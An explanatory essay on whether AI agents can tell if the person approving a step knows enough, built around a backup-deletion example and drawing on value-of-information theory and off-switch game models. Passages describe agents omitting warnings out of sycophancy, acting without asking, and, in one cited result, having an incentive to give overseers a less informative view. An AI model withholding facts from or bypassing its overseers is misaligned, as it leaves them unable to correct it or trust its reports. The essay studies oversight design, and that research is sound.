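# Can an AI agent judge whether a person knows enough to decide well?

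## Handing a decision to a person who may not know enough

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person, plans its own steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a company's database. Most current agents combine a large language model with what *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls an action layer, the software through which the model's choices take effect in other systems. Agents make mistakes, some of them irreversible, so the people who build and deploy them usually have a person watch the work or approve certain steps in advance. The European Union's AI Act treats this human oversight as a primary safeguard, and commercial agents ask their users for approval as they run (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026).

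Handing a decision to a person relies on the person choosing at least as well as the agent would have, which is not a safe assumption in general. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. One of many possible explanations is that the people did not know enough when they decided. Whether an agent can judge this before it hands over a decision remains an open question.

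An agent that manages a company's customer database might be asked to cut storage costs. It finds a large table of old orders that no program has read for four months. It asks the manager in charge for permission to delete the table and tells her that a backup exists. She remembers that the company backs up everything every night, so she approves. An hour before asking, the agent had opened a log file containing warnings from the last few backup runs. The manager doesn't know about these warnings, or that the backup may be missing several weeks of orders.

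The manager here is the *overseer*, the person who supervises an agent's work or to whom the agent may pass a decision. The agent left the choice to her instead of making it, which is called *deferral*. *Routing* a decision means choosing whether the agent or a person makes it, and which person. This decision would have been better routed to a database administrator who reads the backup reports each morning. The manager's *information state* is what she knows and believes about the matter when she decides. It can contain false beliefs as well as gaps, and here a false belief causes the harm. She would ask about the backup if she realised that she knew nothing about it, but she has no reason to ask because she thinks the copy is complete.

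*Decision quality* is how well a choice can be expected to serve the decision's own aims, regardless of how it turns out. Even if the backup proves to be complete and the company loses nothing, the manager's approval was a poor decision, because she accepted a risk she would have refused had she seen it. A manager who reads the log, judges the missing weeks to be worthless and approves could regret it later and still have decided well. A year of approvals without an accident is therefore weak evidence that the people who gave them knew what they were approving.

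Nothing in the request would have alerted her. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action, and a deletion command names a table without describing the state of its backup. A manager who had only agreed that morning to "remove unused tables" would be even less able to notice the problem, because someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes an approve-or-reject checkpoint as "satisfiable by a human who understands nothing about the output", while allowing that a one-word approval can also follow real deliberation. The agent receives only the word, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of approval.

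### Skill, time, attention and authority

A person can have all the relevant facts and still decide badly. Passi and Singh advise organisations to assign oversight only together with the time, training, authority and domain expertise that make intervention meaningful, none of which is information about the case at hand. The manager might see the backup warnings but lack the *skill* to tell a harmless one from a serious one, or have the skill but only thirty seconds of *time*. She might no longer be paying *attention* because this is the fortieth request of the day. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve, and OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023) made a similar point about people who must approve many decisions quickly. She might also lack the *authority* to do what the facts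 call for, such as ordering a fresh backup before anyone deletes anything. In the extreme case, the agent has already taken an irreversible step before it asks, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes as notification rather than control.

These conditions need to be distinguished from a lack of information because they have different remedies. One sentence about the warnings corrects the manager's false belief, but it does not help a manager who cannot interpret it, and a stream of such sentences uses up the attention she needs to read any of them. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that runs a user's social media accounts and reports every draft, schedule change and trend. The user overlooks one of dozens of updates and so does not know that the agent has moved a post to coincide with a sensitive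 industry event.

The conditions also depend on one another. The manager could find the log herself if she had an hour to spare, access to the server and some training, so how much an agent must tell a person depends on what that person is able to find out. A wrong approval also looks much the same from outside, whatever caused it. If overseers in an experiment miss an agent's errors, that alone does not show that they lacked information, because they may have had it on the screen and missed it because they were tired.

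### What counts as an informed choice

The clearest account of what the person should know comes from work on military systems. The debate about autonomous weapons gave rise to *meaningful human control*, the requirement that people can knowingly influence an automated system's conduct and answer for it. A NATO research task group, HFM-ET-178, held that such control requires people to be able to make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system and so bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) report this account in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*. They explain that a choice is informed when the person sufficiently understands both the situation and the system, and can predict how the system will behave and how that will affect the environment.

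In the table example, the manager understands the situation if she knows about the backup. To understand the system, she must know, for example, whether this agent's "delete" moves a table to a recoverable area or destroys it. She needs both kinds of knowledge to predict that some orders will be permanently lost if the agent runs the command tonight. The time in question may be seconds, but van der Waa and colleagues read the definition as also covering choices that people make hours or months ahead, while preparing a mission or designing a system. The manager could therefore have exercised informed control in the spring by ruling that no agent may delete a table whose latest backup carries a warning. The agent would then not have needed to ask her, but she could have made this rule only if she had thought of backups at the time.

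Human-factors researchers use a related term, *situation awareness*, for perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The manager would perceive that the backup runs ended with warnings, understand that some orders may exist only in the live table, and anticipate that the accounts department will look for them in January. Mitchell and colleagues' definition covers only perception and understanding. Anticipation is hard to do without in approvals, because the person is judging something that has not happened yet.

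The NATO account does not define "sufficient". The manager needs only the facts that would change her choice, not everything about the database. One way to identify those facts is by their *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Van der Waa and colleagues found very few, if any, concrete methods for measuring meaningful human control. They proposed three quantities: how much control people feel they have, whether the team's behaviour complies with written ethical guidelines, and whether it complies with the person's own moral values. None of these measures what the person knew. The manager with the false belief could feel fully in control, and her approval would break no guideline if none mentioned backups.

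An overseer also needs to know more as the agent becomes more autonomous. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an effective approver must assess each decision point as an expert in the task, guard against unintended outcomes, follow the agent's multi-step plan and keep track of its goals, current state and earlier actions. They observe that governance frameworks list such abilities but contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet these demands at each decision. *Agent transparency*, the degree to which an agent shows the overseer its actions, reasons, expectations and uncertainty, can supply some of this knowledge but cannot guarantee that the overseer takes it in.

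### When the agent is the one that delegates

An AI agent that stops to ask a person for a decision is delegating that decision to them. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), covers delegation from people to AI and from AI to people in one framework. It defines delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work, and counts "AI agent delegates to a human" among its basic forms. This already happens in ride-hailing and logistics, where software allocates jobs to workers. The paper also lists deleting a database as an irreversible task that needs stricter controls, and says agents should get explicit confirmation before any such step, so by its rules the agent was right to ask the manager.

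Whether handing the decision to the manager was useful depends on what the agent knew about her. Tomašev and colleagues write that a person who delegates to an agent needs an accurate picture of what the agent can do, and that agents that delegate "need to have good models of the capability of the humans and AIs" to whom they delegate. An organisation can record capability because it changes slowly, and they discuss registries of skills and past work, digital certificates and reputations. Such a record could show that the manager is competent, experienced and usually right, but not whether she has heard about last night's backup. What she knows differs from one decision to the next and may change in the time it takes to read an email.

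The framework comes closer to this in its discussion of dynamic assessment, which requires the delegator to infer the other party's current state rather than rely on reputation alone. But the details it lists describe a machine, or at most a busy person: computing capacity, budget, how full a model's context window is, current load and expected duration. Elsewhere, it calls for agents to form mental models of each human they delegate to but doesn't specify how. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that current systems lack robust ways to assess even competence, reliability and intent.

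Tomašev and colleagues' discussion of the *authority gradient* bears more directly on the manager. The term comes from aviation and describes a gap in capability, experience or authority so wide that it impedes communication and leads to errors. Researchers have since studied it in medicine. A senior person may wrongly assume that a junior colleague knows something and leave it out of an instruction, or the junior colleague may notice a problem and not dare to mention it. When Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI, the more capable agent misjudges the recipient's capability rather than their knowledge, and hands over a task that is too complex. For an agent seeking approval, misjudging what the person knows seems more worrying. A competent manager can easily answer "may I delete this table?", but will answer wrongly if the request omits a fact the decision depends on.

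In the manager's case, unlike the aviation picture, the person with more authority knows less. The manager has the authority, but the agent has read the log. The agent may leave the warnings out of its request because it assumes she has seen them. It may also leave them out because of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with the people they serve, which Tomašev and colleagues give as a reason why agents may fail to challenge instructions. Here, someone told the agent to cut storage costs, and the warnings are a reason not to.

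### What an agent can observe about the person

Published guidance on when agents should stop and ask a person mostly considers factors other than whether that person knows enough to decide well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, calibrated to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) has agents weigh the burden of interrupting someone against the risk of acting alone. Both approaches are sensible, but neither accounts for the chance that the person will make the wrong decision.

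Some invented figures show why that omission matters. Suppose the agent, deciding alone, would choose rightly in 80 of 100 cases like this one. Managers who have read the backup log would choose rightly in 95, and managers who have not would do so in 60. Deferring therefore gets 15 more cases right if the managers are informed and 20 fewer if they are not. The agent's own figure is 80 either way, so it cannot work out which kind of manager it is dealing with by examining its own uncertainty. If it cannot tell them apart, always deferring gives better results than never deferring only when more than about 57 per cent of managers have read the log. Higher stakes make a mistake in either direction more harmful but do not help the agent tell the managers apart.

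Developers can run an agent on thousands of tasks with known answers, compare its stated confidence with its results and correct the difference, though this is far from easy. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (April 2026) withheld information that agents needed and measured whether they noticed. The frontier models it tested passed 75–89 per cent of tasks with complete information, but 4–24 per cent when they had to decide whether to ask. The missing facts concerned the agent's own task, so the benchmark could score the agent against them. An agent has much less evidence about what a person knows. It has a record of what it sent them, their job title, the time they took to reply and perhaps earlier messages. The manager's quick approval could equally come from someone who has read the log or someone who has never heard of it.

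In this case the agent should attach the warnings to its request, but it has also read several hundred other lines of log and would have to pick out the relevant one. Bansal and colleagues argue that the right level of detail may depend on what the user currently understands. Steps the user already expects may need little description, while the agent should give advance notice of surprising ones. They suggest that an agent could model its uncertainty about what the user understands, including whether a planned step would surprise them, and use that to decide when to contact them. This is close to what the manager's agent would need, although the paper is mainly about what people understand of the agent's behaviour, whereas the manager needs to know about a backup.

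OpenAI's white paper comes closest to stating the problem. It says that a "key challenge" for a company deploying an agent is ensuring that users have enough context to understand what an approval implies, and it lists which design practices would achieve this as an open question. It leaves this for designers to settle in advance for users in general, and does not discuss whether the agent could judge it in an individual case. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* that agents must defer complex or ambiguous decisions to human experts. A few lines later, they list theory-of-mind reasoning, which means working out what other people know and believe, among the abilities that agents' limitations often impair. An agent would need that reasoning to tell whether an expert knows enough to make the decision at hand.

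Asking for permission is sometimes enough when the user has *side information*, relevant facts that the agent cannot observe. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that clears old files from a server and, without asking, deletes project documents that its user still needed and had meant to review. A request for permission would probably have saved them. In the database example, the agent has the missing fact and the user doesn't, so asking only for permission gets the table deleted.

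## A test for enough information and what an agent must estimate to apply it

Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a method for working out which missing facts matter to a decision and how much they are worth. They designed it for people examining their own decisions, and it is much harder for an agent to apply to someone else's.

### Howard's clairvoyant

Ronald Howard set out the method in "Information Value Theory" (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984). He objected to measuring information by probability alone, as Claude Shannon's theory of communication does, because someone making a decision also cares about the consequences. On Shannon's measure, the news that you have lost everything on the stock market carries the same amount of information as the news that you are having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally likely.

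Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity before a decision. The answer is worth the expected profit of deciding with it minus the expected profit of deciding without it. To calculate the expected profit with the answer, one finds the best decision for each possible answer and averages the resulting profits, weighted by the probability one currently gives each answer. No real investigation can reveal more about the quantity than the clairvoyant, so an investigation of that quantity is worth at most this much.

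His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. If it bids *b*, its chance of winning is 1 − *b*/2 and its expected margin is *b* − 1/2. Its expected profit is the product of the two, which is highest at a bid of 5/4, where it equals 27/96. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to that. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. Knowing the rival bid is more valuable because the company can then bid just below it, or stay out when the price is too low. Knowing its own cost helps the company choose a price but not predict whether that price will win.

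Learning both facts would add 29/96, which is more than the two separate values combined. An agent therefore can't decide which facts to share by scoring each one separately. For example, a backup warning's code number and the manual page that explains the code may each be useless without the other.

Under the test that Howard's method implies, a person has enough information when nothing more they could learn, on its own or in combination, would improve the decision by enough to justify the money, time or effort of learning it. How much they already know matters only because it affects what they would choose and what they could gain by learning more.

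### The manager's approval in numbers

Suppose that deleting the table from the database gains the company 10 if the backup is complete and loses it 100 if not, while refusing gives 0. The agent has read the log and puts the chance of an incomplete backup at 0.2. The manager hasn't read it and puts the chance at 0.05. Someone could restore the backup to a test server and count the orders, which would show whether the backup is complete. The company would then delete the table only if it was.

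| | By the agent's figures | By the manager's figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an incomplete backup | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Approve without checking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5 |
| Refuse without checking | 0 | 0 |
| Check, then delete only if complete | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| Gain from checking instead of approving | 20 | 5 |

The manager approves because she expects 4.5 from approving and 0 from refusing. If the check costs 6, she knows enough by her own figures but too little by the agent's, even though both did the arithmetic correctly.

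Howard's notation attaches a state of information to every probability, but his example has only one decision-maker, so the same beliefs are used to value new information and to make the decision. In the manager's case, the agent values the check and the manager decides. If the agent were deciding for itself with the same estimate of 0.2, it would refuse, and would value the check at 8. Its figure of 20 for the manager adds the loss of 12 it expects if she approves, which she could avoid without any check by refusing.

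With these payoffs, the manager should approve if she puts the chance of an incomplete backup below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. By her own figures, a check costing 6 is worth buying only if her estimate lies between 6 and 40 per cent. She is sure enough to approve without a check below that range and to refuse without one above it. A manager who thinks the backup is as likely to be incomplete as complete therefore has enough information to refuse, because a check would add only 5, which is less than it costs. A manager who puts the chance at 10 per cent is much less uncertain about the backup but does not have enough information, because a check would add 9.

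The answer also depends on the stakes and the cost of the check. If the gain and the loss were both ten times larger, the check would be worth 50 to the manager by her own figures, and she would want it even with the same beliefs about the backup. At the original stakes, she and the agent would both think the check worth doing if it cost 3.

A new option can make the disagreement harmless. Suppose the company could move the table to cheaper storage, gaining 7 whether or not the backup is complete. The manager would prefer this to deletion. A check would then be worth 2.85 by her figures and 2.4 by the agent's. Both values are below the check's cost of 6, so she and the agent would agree that she knows enough. She would still be wrong about the backup, but her error would no longer matter much. An agent that can't find out what a person knows may still be able to offer an option that depends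 less on that knowledge.

### What the agent has to estimate

The example gave the agent the manager's estimate of 5 per cent, but a real agent would have to infer it from the little it can observe about her. It would not always need an exact figure. Anyone whose estimate is below 9 per cent will approve unless they check, and the agent expects that approval to yield −12 whatever the estimate is. Predicting whether she would accept the offer of a check requires more precision, because she would decline at 5 per cent but accept at 7 per cent. Her emails seem unlikely to show which of these estimates she holds.

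The agent would also have to predict how she would use new facts. Telling her about the warnings is much easier than restoring a backup. If the warnings raise her estimate to 20 per cent, she will refuse, and telling her will have been worth 12 by the agent's figures. She would then also find the check worthwhile, since the 8 it would add exceeds the 6 it would use up. But if she has seen similar warnings for years and they have always been harmless, these may raise her estimate only from 5 to 5.5 per cent. In that case she will approve without a check, and telling her will have been worth nothing.

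In Howard's theory, free information never makes the expected result worse, judged by the decision-maker's own beliefs, because they can always ignore it. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) allows the value of information to be negative, because extra information can make human decisions worse. The paper estimates this value from data, as an average over decision-makers rather than for one person.

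The agent also does not know what the manager values. It assumed that an incomplete backup would cost the company 100. She may know that the company planned to discard most of these orders anyway, so losing them would cost only 20. Approval would then yield 4 even by the agent's estimate of 0.2, and the check would add only another 4, less than its cost. She would know enough to approve, even though her belief about the backup would be as false as before. An agent that compared her beliefs with its own, without asking what the orders were worth to her, would wrongly flag her as knowing too little.

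Side information causes the most trouble, because it can reverse the agent's conclusion about whether it or the manager is mistaken. Suppose the manager's 5 per cent comes from a phone call in which the database administrator told her that he had rerun the failed backups that afternoon. She has not read the log, but she knows more than the agent does. If her estimate is right, a check costing 6 is worth 5, so an agent that insists on one wastes 1. An agent that blocks the deletion loses 4.5. The agent's calculation would be the same as before, because it would still use its own 0.2 and her 0.05. The difference between the two estimates shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. The agent might also have misread the log, if this backup program prints the same warning after every successful run.

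The agent could try to allow for this by assigning a probability *q* that the manager has heard something that makes 0.05 the right estimate, and assuming that 0.2 is right otherwise. Compared with her approval, the check is then worth 20 − 15*q*. That exceeds 6 unless *q* is above about 93 per cent, so the check remains a good precaution even if she is quite likely to be better informed. If no check were possible, the agent should prefer her approval to a refusal once *q* passed about 73 per cent. To apply these thresholds, the agent still has to estimate *q*, the probability that she has this information. There are formal models of private information for working out how far one side should give way to the other in such cases.

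### Asking the manager

An agent that doesn't know what a person believes or wants can ask, and this is often the right response to these difficulties. It might learn about the phone call or the company's plan to discard the orders, neither of which it could have worked out from the log.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, divide the burden of asking into the interruption, the person's time in answering and the delay to the task. They model several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and can answer one question at a time. They prove that no policy that treats each task separately is optimal, because each question can hold up the others. An agent deciding whether to question the manager would therefore need to know what else is waiting for her. In 864 simulated sets of tasks, the burden was 18–31 per cent lower on average under a policy that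 took account of how pairs of tasks delay each other than under three standard rules for when to ask.

Their model assumes that the person answers correctly. It is meant for cases where the person can supply a requirement the agent lacks, such as a manager telling a purchasing agent the longest acceptable delivery time. They also cite work from 2026 that applies the value of information to agents' questions about missing settings for a software tool. In both cases, the agent is the one who lacks information. The database manager lacks information about a backup that she believes is complete, and the agent needs to know whether she can tell that something is missing.

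"Do you know enough to decide?" is a poor question for that purpose, because the manager's answer would depend on the same false belief that the agent is trying to detect. By her own figures, she would be right to say yes, since a check would gain her 5 and cost 6. Even without a false belief, people seem to be bad at noticing that they have heard only part of a story.

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested this with 1,261 people in the United States. Participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and the arguments for only one side. The two groups rated their information equally adequate and themselves equally competent to decide.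 About 55 per cent of the control group recommended merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among those who read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who read only the arguments against.

The people who had read less were also more confident, averaging 71 on a 100-point scale against 65 for the control group. Asking whether they still had questions about important details would not have identified them either, since every group answered near the middle of the scale. When Gehlbach and colleagues showed some of them the missing arguments, their average confidence fell to 67 and their recommendations overall came close to the control group's. This was an online survey about an imaginary school, and a manager with her own company's records at risk might be more careful. But the participants were like her in one important way, because they had read nothing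 that indicated anything was missing.

Experiments on delegation between people and AI show a related weakness. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), report that people and an AI working together did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to hand over, but not when the people chose. In the experiment described in an earlier working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), participants sorted 100 photographs into categories, with ten possible answers for each. The AI alone got 77 per cent right and people alone about 72. People who could pass images to the AI got 74 per cent right, which was not a statistically significant gain over people alone. When the AI passed images to people, the two together got 87 per cent right.

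Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment to find the reason. They advised some participants to delegate any image they weren't certain about to the AI. These participants delegated 34 per cent of images instead of 13, so they were willing to use the AI, but their accuracy rose by only about two points, again too little to be significant. They delegated the images that felt hard to them, but among the images that people in general found hardest, participants' certainty was almost unrelated to how hard the image was. In a further experiment, showing people the correct answer after every image did not measurably change their accuracy or how often they delegated.

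Wang and colleagues cite these experiments as consistent with their assumption of correct answers, which is odd because people working alone misclassified more than a quarter of the images. The results do suggest that asking people how sure they are has some value. In the second experiment's baseline group, participants who kept an image were right 43 per cent of the time when they rated their certainty at 1 out of 4, and 52, 68 and 87 per cent of the time at ratings of 2, 3 and 4. An agent could learn something from such ratings, especially over many decisions, but they are less useful in a case like the manager's. The participants could see the whole image and were judging their own ability to recognise it, whereas she is missing a fact. If she firmly believed something false, she would probably rate her certainty at 4.

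The AI that did so well at handing over images relied on an average instead of judging each person. It passed on an image whenever its confidence was below 71.7 per cent, the average accuracy of people working alone. Participants had classified every image, and Fügener and colleagues worked out afterwards which of their answers the AI would have used, so the 87 per cent result does not include the effects of interruptions or delay. The result shows that an average can be a good enough guide when people's mistakes differ from the AI's and the AI's confidence is accurate.

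Giving the manager a little information might make her answers less reliable. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, which reports two experiments on diagnosing illness, brief exposure to relevant knowledge made participants substantially overconfident, and this affected their willingness to look for more information. When they had to go through all the information, they diagnosed less accurately than people with no such knowledge or with more of it. The gap disappeared when participants could choose when to stop. A single line about "minor backup warnings" could plausibly leave the manager feeling that she had dealt with the question, though diagnosis is very different from database maintenance.

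The agent would do better to ask her how likely she thinks the backup is to be incomplete, and why. She might answer 5 per cent because "we back up every night" or because "the administrator reran the failed jobs this afternoon", but only the second reason gives the agent grounds to change its own estimate. The agent can include the warnings in the same message, so that she also learns what it knows. This approach depends on her giving her real reasons, and by the fortieth request of the day she may type "we have backups" just to get rid of the question.

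## Theory of deference when each side knows something the other does not

In the database example, the agent has read a log that the manager hasn't seen, and the manager may have had a phone call the agent doesn't know about. Game theory has models of situations like this, where two players want the same outcome but have different information. The models closest to deferral come from research on whether a machine would let a person switch it off. They also help with the more everyday question of who should decide when neither side knows everything.

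### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. The action is worth *U* to the person, who knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Stopping is worth 0. A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either. In the database example, waiting for a person who knew *U* would be worth 8 to the agent, as much as a free check of the backup.

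Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes. Their example is a car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their model, people err often when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is, and a single number sets how error-prone they are. If that number is 10, a person wrongly stops a deletion worth 10 about 27 per cent of the time, but allows one worth −100 only about once in 22,000 times. No value of the number produces the database manager's mistake, because a harmless deletion and a ruinous one look the same to her and she approves both every time.

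### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows. A *state* is one complete way things could be, and both sides know how likely each state is. Each side receives a private observation, which depends on the state but need not reveal all of it. The agent then acts, stops or waits for the person's answer. Both sides receive the same payoff, which depends only on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of rules, one for the agent and one for the person, with the highest expected payoff.

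In their main example, a person wants an agent to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent gets code for the job from another agent and inspects it. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. She cannot see which it is. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

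| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

Suppose the agent always asks whether to run the code, without saying whether it is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running it, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. Refusals give 0 and approvals give −1 or +5, so the average over the four states is 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she answers as before and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of rules for the agent and her does as well. The agent is therefore wrong to ask her about every decision, even though she is perfectly rational and knows her own system.

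The best result of all comes from telling her the code type. She can then decide every case correctly, and the average is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The same payoffs also give the results of two other arrangements:

| What the agent does | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Never asks, and runs only legacy code | 1/2 |
| Always asks, without stating the code type | 1 |
| Drops legacy code and asks about modern code | 5/4 |
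| Runs legacy code unasked and asks about modern code | 7/4 |
| States the code type and lets her decide every case | 2 |

The person lacks one fact, which is whether the code is legacy or modern. Many organisations would want a rule that the agent may never run code without approval. That rule lowers the best possible payoff from 7/4 to 5/4 if the agent cannot tell the person which type of code it has seen, but does not lower it if the agent can.

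She could instead tell the agent her version number and let it decide, which would also yield 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions. In practice, the choice then depends on whose information is easier to pass on. The database agent can quote the backup warnings in one line, whereas the manager would struggle to write down everything she knows about which orders matter to the company. This is a reason for the agent to send her the warnings and let her decide.

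Partial communication has less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent has three possible observations, two of which are rare but high-stakes. If the agent cannot send messages, it always defers. If it has two messages, it uses them to report which rare observation it has made and acts alone on the common one, so it hardly ever defers. With three messages, it can report every observation and can go back to always deferring.

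### When more knowledge leads to less deference

The result of the original off-switch game still holds under a narrower condition. Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if its observation is *redundant*, meaning that it adds no information about the state to what the person has observed. This is true even if the person is far from knowing the whole state. If the person's observation is redundant instead, the agent never needs to defer.

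Suppose the database agent sees only a dashboard that summarises the backup log, while the administrator reads the full log. The agent can leave every decision to her, even if neither knows for certain that the backup is complete. If the manager has had the phone call, the theorem does not settle who should decide in her case, because neither side's information is then redundant.

For cases like hers, one might expect an agent to defer more as the person learns more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a second file-deletion example. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

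| | Type A code | Type B code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of her version number, she approves on version 2.0 and refuses on either version 1 system, where running the code is worth −3/4 on average. The agent's best rule is then to ask every time, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, she refuses only on version 1.0. The agent's best rule is then to run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the average payoff to 4/3.

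The agent stops asking her about type A code because her answers about it have become worse. Her new rule is right for type B code on all three versions. For type A it is wrong on both older versions, since she turns down a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and accepts a loss of 2 on version 1.1. Her decisions are better on average than before, and the payoff would be 7/6 if the agent still asked her every time. But she did better on type A code when she knew less, so an agent that chose whom to ask by how much each person knows would get these cases wrong.

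The value of telling her the code type also depends on what she already knows. If she can see the whole version number, telling her raises the average from 4/3 to 5/3. If she sees only the first digit, it adds nothing, because she would still refuse both types of code on a version 1 system. An agent that doesn't know how much of the version number she can see cannot work out how much telling her would help.

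Giving the agent more information can likewise make it ask more often. Garber and colleagues describe an agent that fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. Its fixes always help a novice, but they help an expert only when there are many bugs. If the agent can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few, it asks when there are few and otherwise fixes them without asking. If it can also tell "some" from "many", it asks when there are some as well, because it now knows that an expert would be better off refusing the fixes in that case.

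### What a request reveals

An agent that asks only about modern code reveals the code type by asking. In the first File Deletion Game this makes no difference, because the person would give the same answers anyway. In other games the payoff depends on whether she makes such an inference, and Garber and colleagues examine what happens if she does not.

In their example, the person sees which of three equally likely situations she is in, and the agent observes A or B. Going ahead gains 1 in the first situation and loses 4 in the third, whatever the agent has observed. In the second, it gains 2 under A and loses 3 under B. A person who infers nothing from the fact that the agent is asking refuses in the second situation, because going ahead there averages −1/2. The agent's best policy is then to ask every time, for an average payoff of 1/3. Now suppose she can't tell the first situation from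 the second. Going ahead averages +1/4 across the two, so she approves in both. The agent asks under A and stops under B, and the average payoff rises to 1/2.

The person who knew less therefore ended up better off. If the better-informed person had understood that the agent asks only under A, she would have approved in the second situation and also averaged 1/2. Garber and colleagues note that an agent facing someone who ignores its signals could have an incentive to give her the less informative view, even though their goals are identical. They cite experiments in which people who cannot coordinate beforehand tend to reason only one or two steps ahead about other players, so a real person could plausibly miss the signal.

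Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works out how much harm this can do. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast retrieval from a top shelf when its sensors detect a partly collapsed bracket. The floor operator cannot read the sensors and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead. If she treats a request as routine, she will approve it, so asking carries a penalty of 100 and gains the robot nothing. The robot makes the retrieval without asking and will probably bring down the stack. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is hazardous, she stops it when it asks.

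The robot also does not know how much the operator minds an accident, and it gives only a 50 per cent chance that she would want to stop a hazardous retrieval. If they share an understanding of what a request means, asking is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 100/840, or about 12 per cent, however unlikely she had thought the hazard was. Without that understanding, she steps in only if her own estimate of the chance of a hazard exceeds about 34 per cent. Her estimate is 30 per cent, so she does not step in.

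Tong shows that this failure can fade over repeated rounds. The operator may learn from accidents that the robot's fast retrievals are dangerous. Or the robot can ask even though she will approve this time, so that she takes the next request seriously. Tong proves that asking like this can be better than never asking, but does not find the best combination of the two approaches.

A request works as a warning only if the agent doesn't ask when it has nothing to warn about. A manager who receives forty requests a day, most of them harmless, has no reason to treat the next one as a warning. Tong suggests making requests scarce or otherwise credible. The robot in this model can only ask or act, but an agent that can write could mention the bracket in its request. If the operator read the request, she wouldn't have to work out why the agent was asking.

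### Testing the assumptions

These results depend on four assumptions that Garber and colleagues state: both sides want the same thing, both know the structure of the game, the person is rational, and asking her uses no time or other resources.

They acknowledge that a shared payoff may not capture everything the person cares about, so an agent that bypasses her to increase that payoff could be doing something she would object to. Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that a shutdown button should work even if the designers made critical errors in the system's starting beliefs or reward function. The File Deletion Game shows how sensitive the advice to act alone can be to such errors. With the original payoffs, running apparently legacy code without asking is better than asking unless the agent misreads the code type more than 37.5 per cent of the time. If a crash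 loses 50 points instead of 5, running the code becomes worse than dropping it once the agent misreads just over 4 per cent of cases. An agent that underestimates the loss from a crash will not notice that its error rate has passed this lower threshold.

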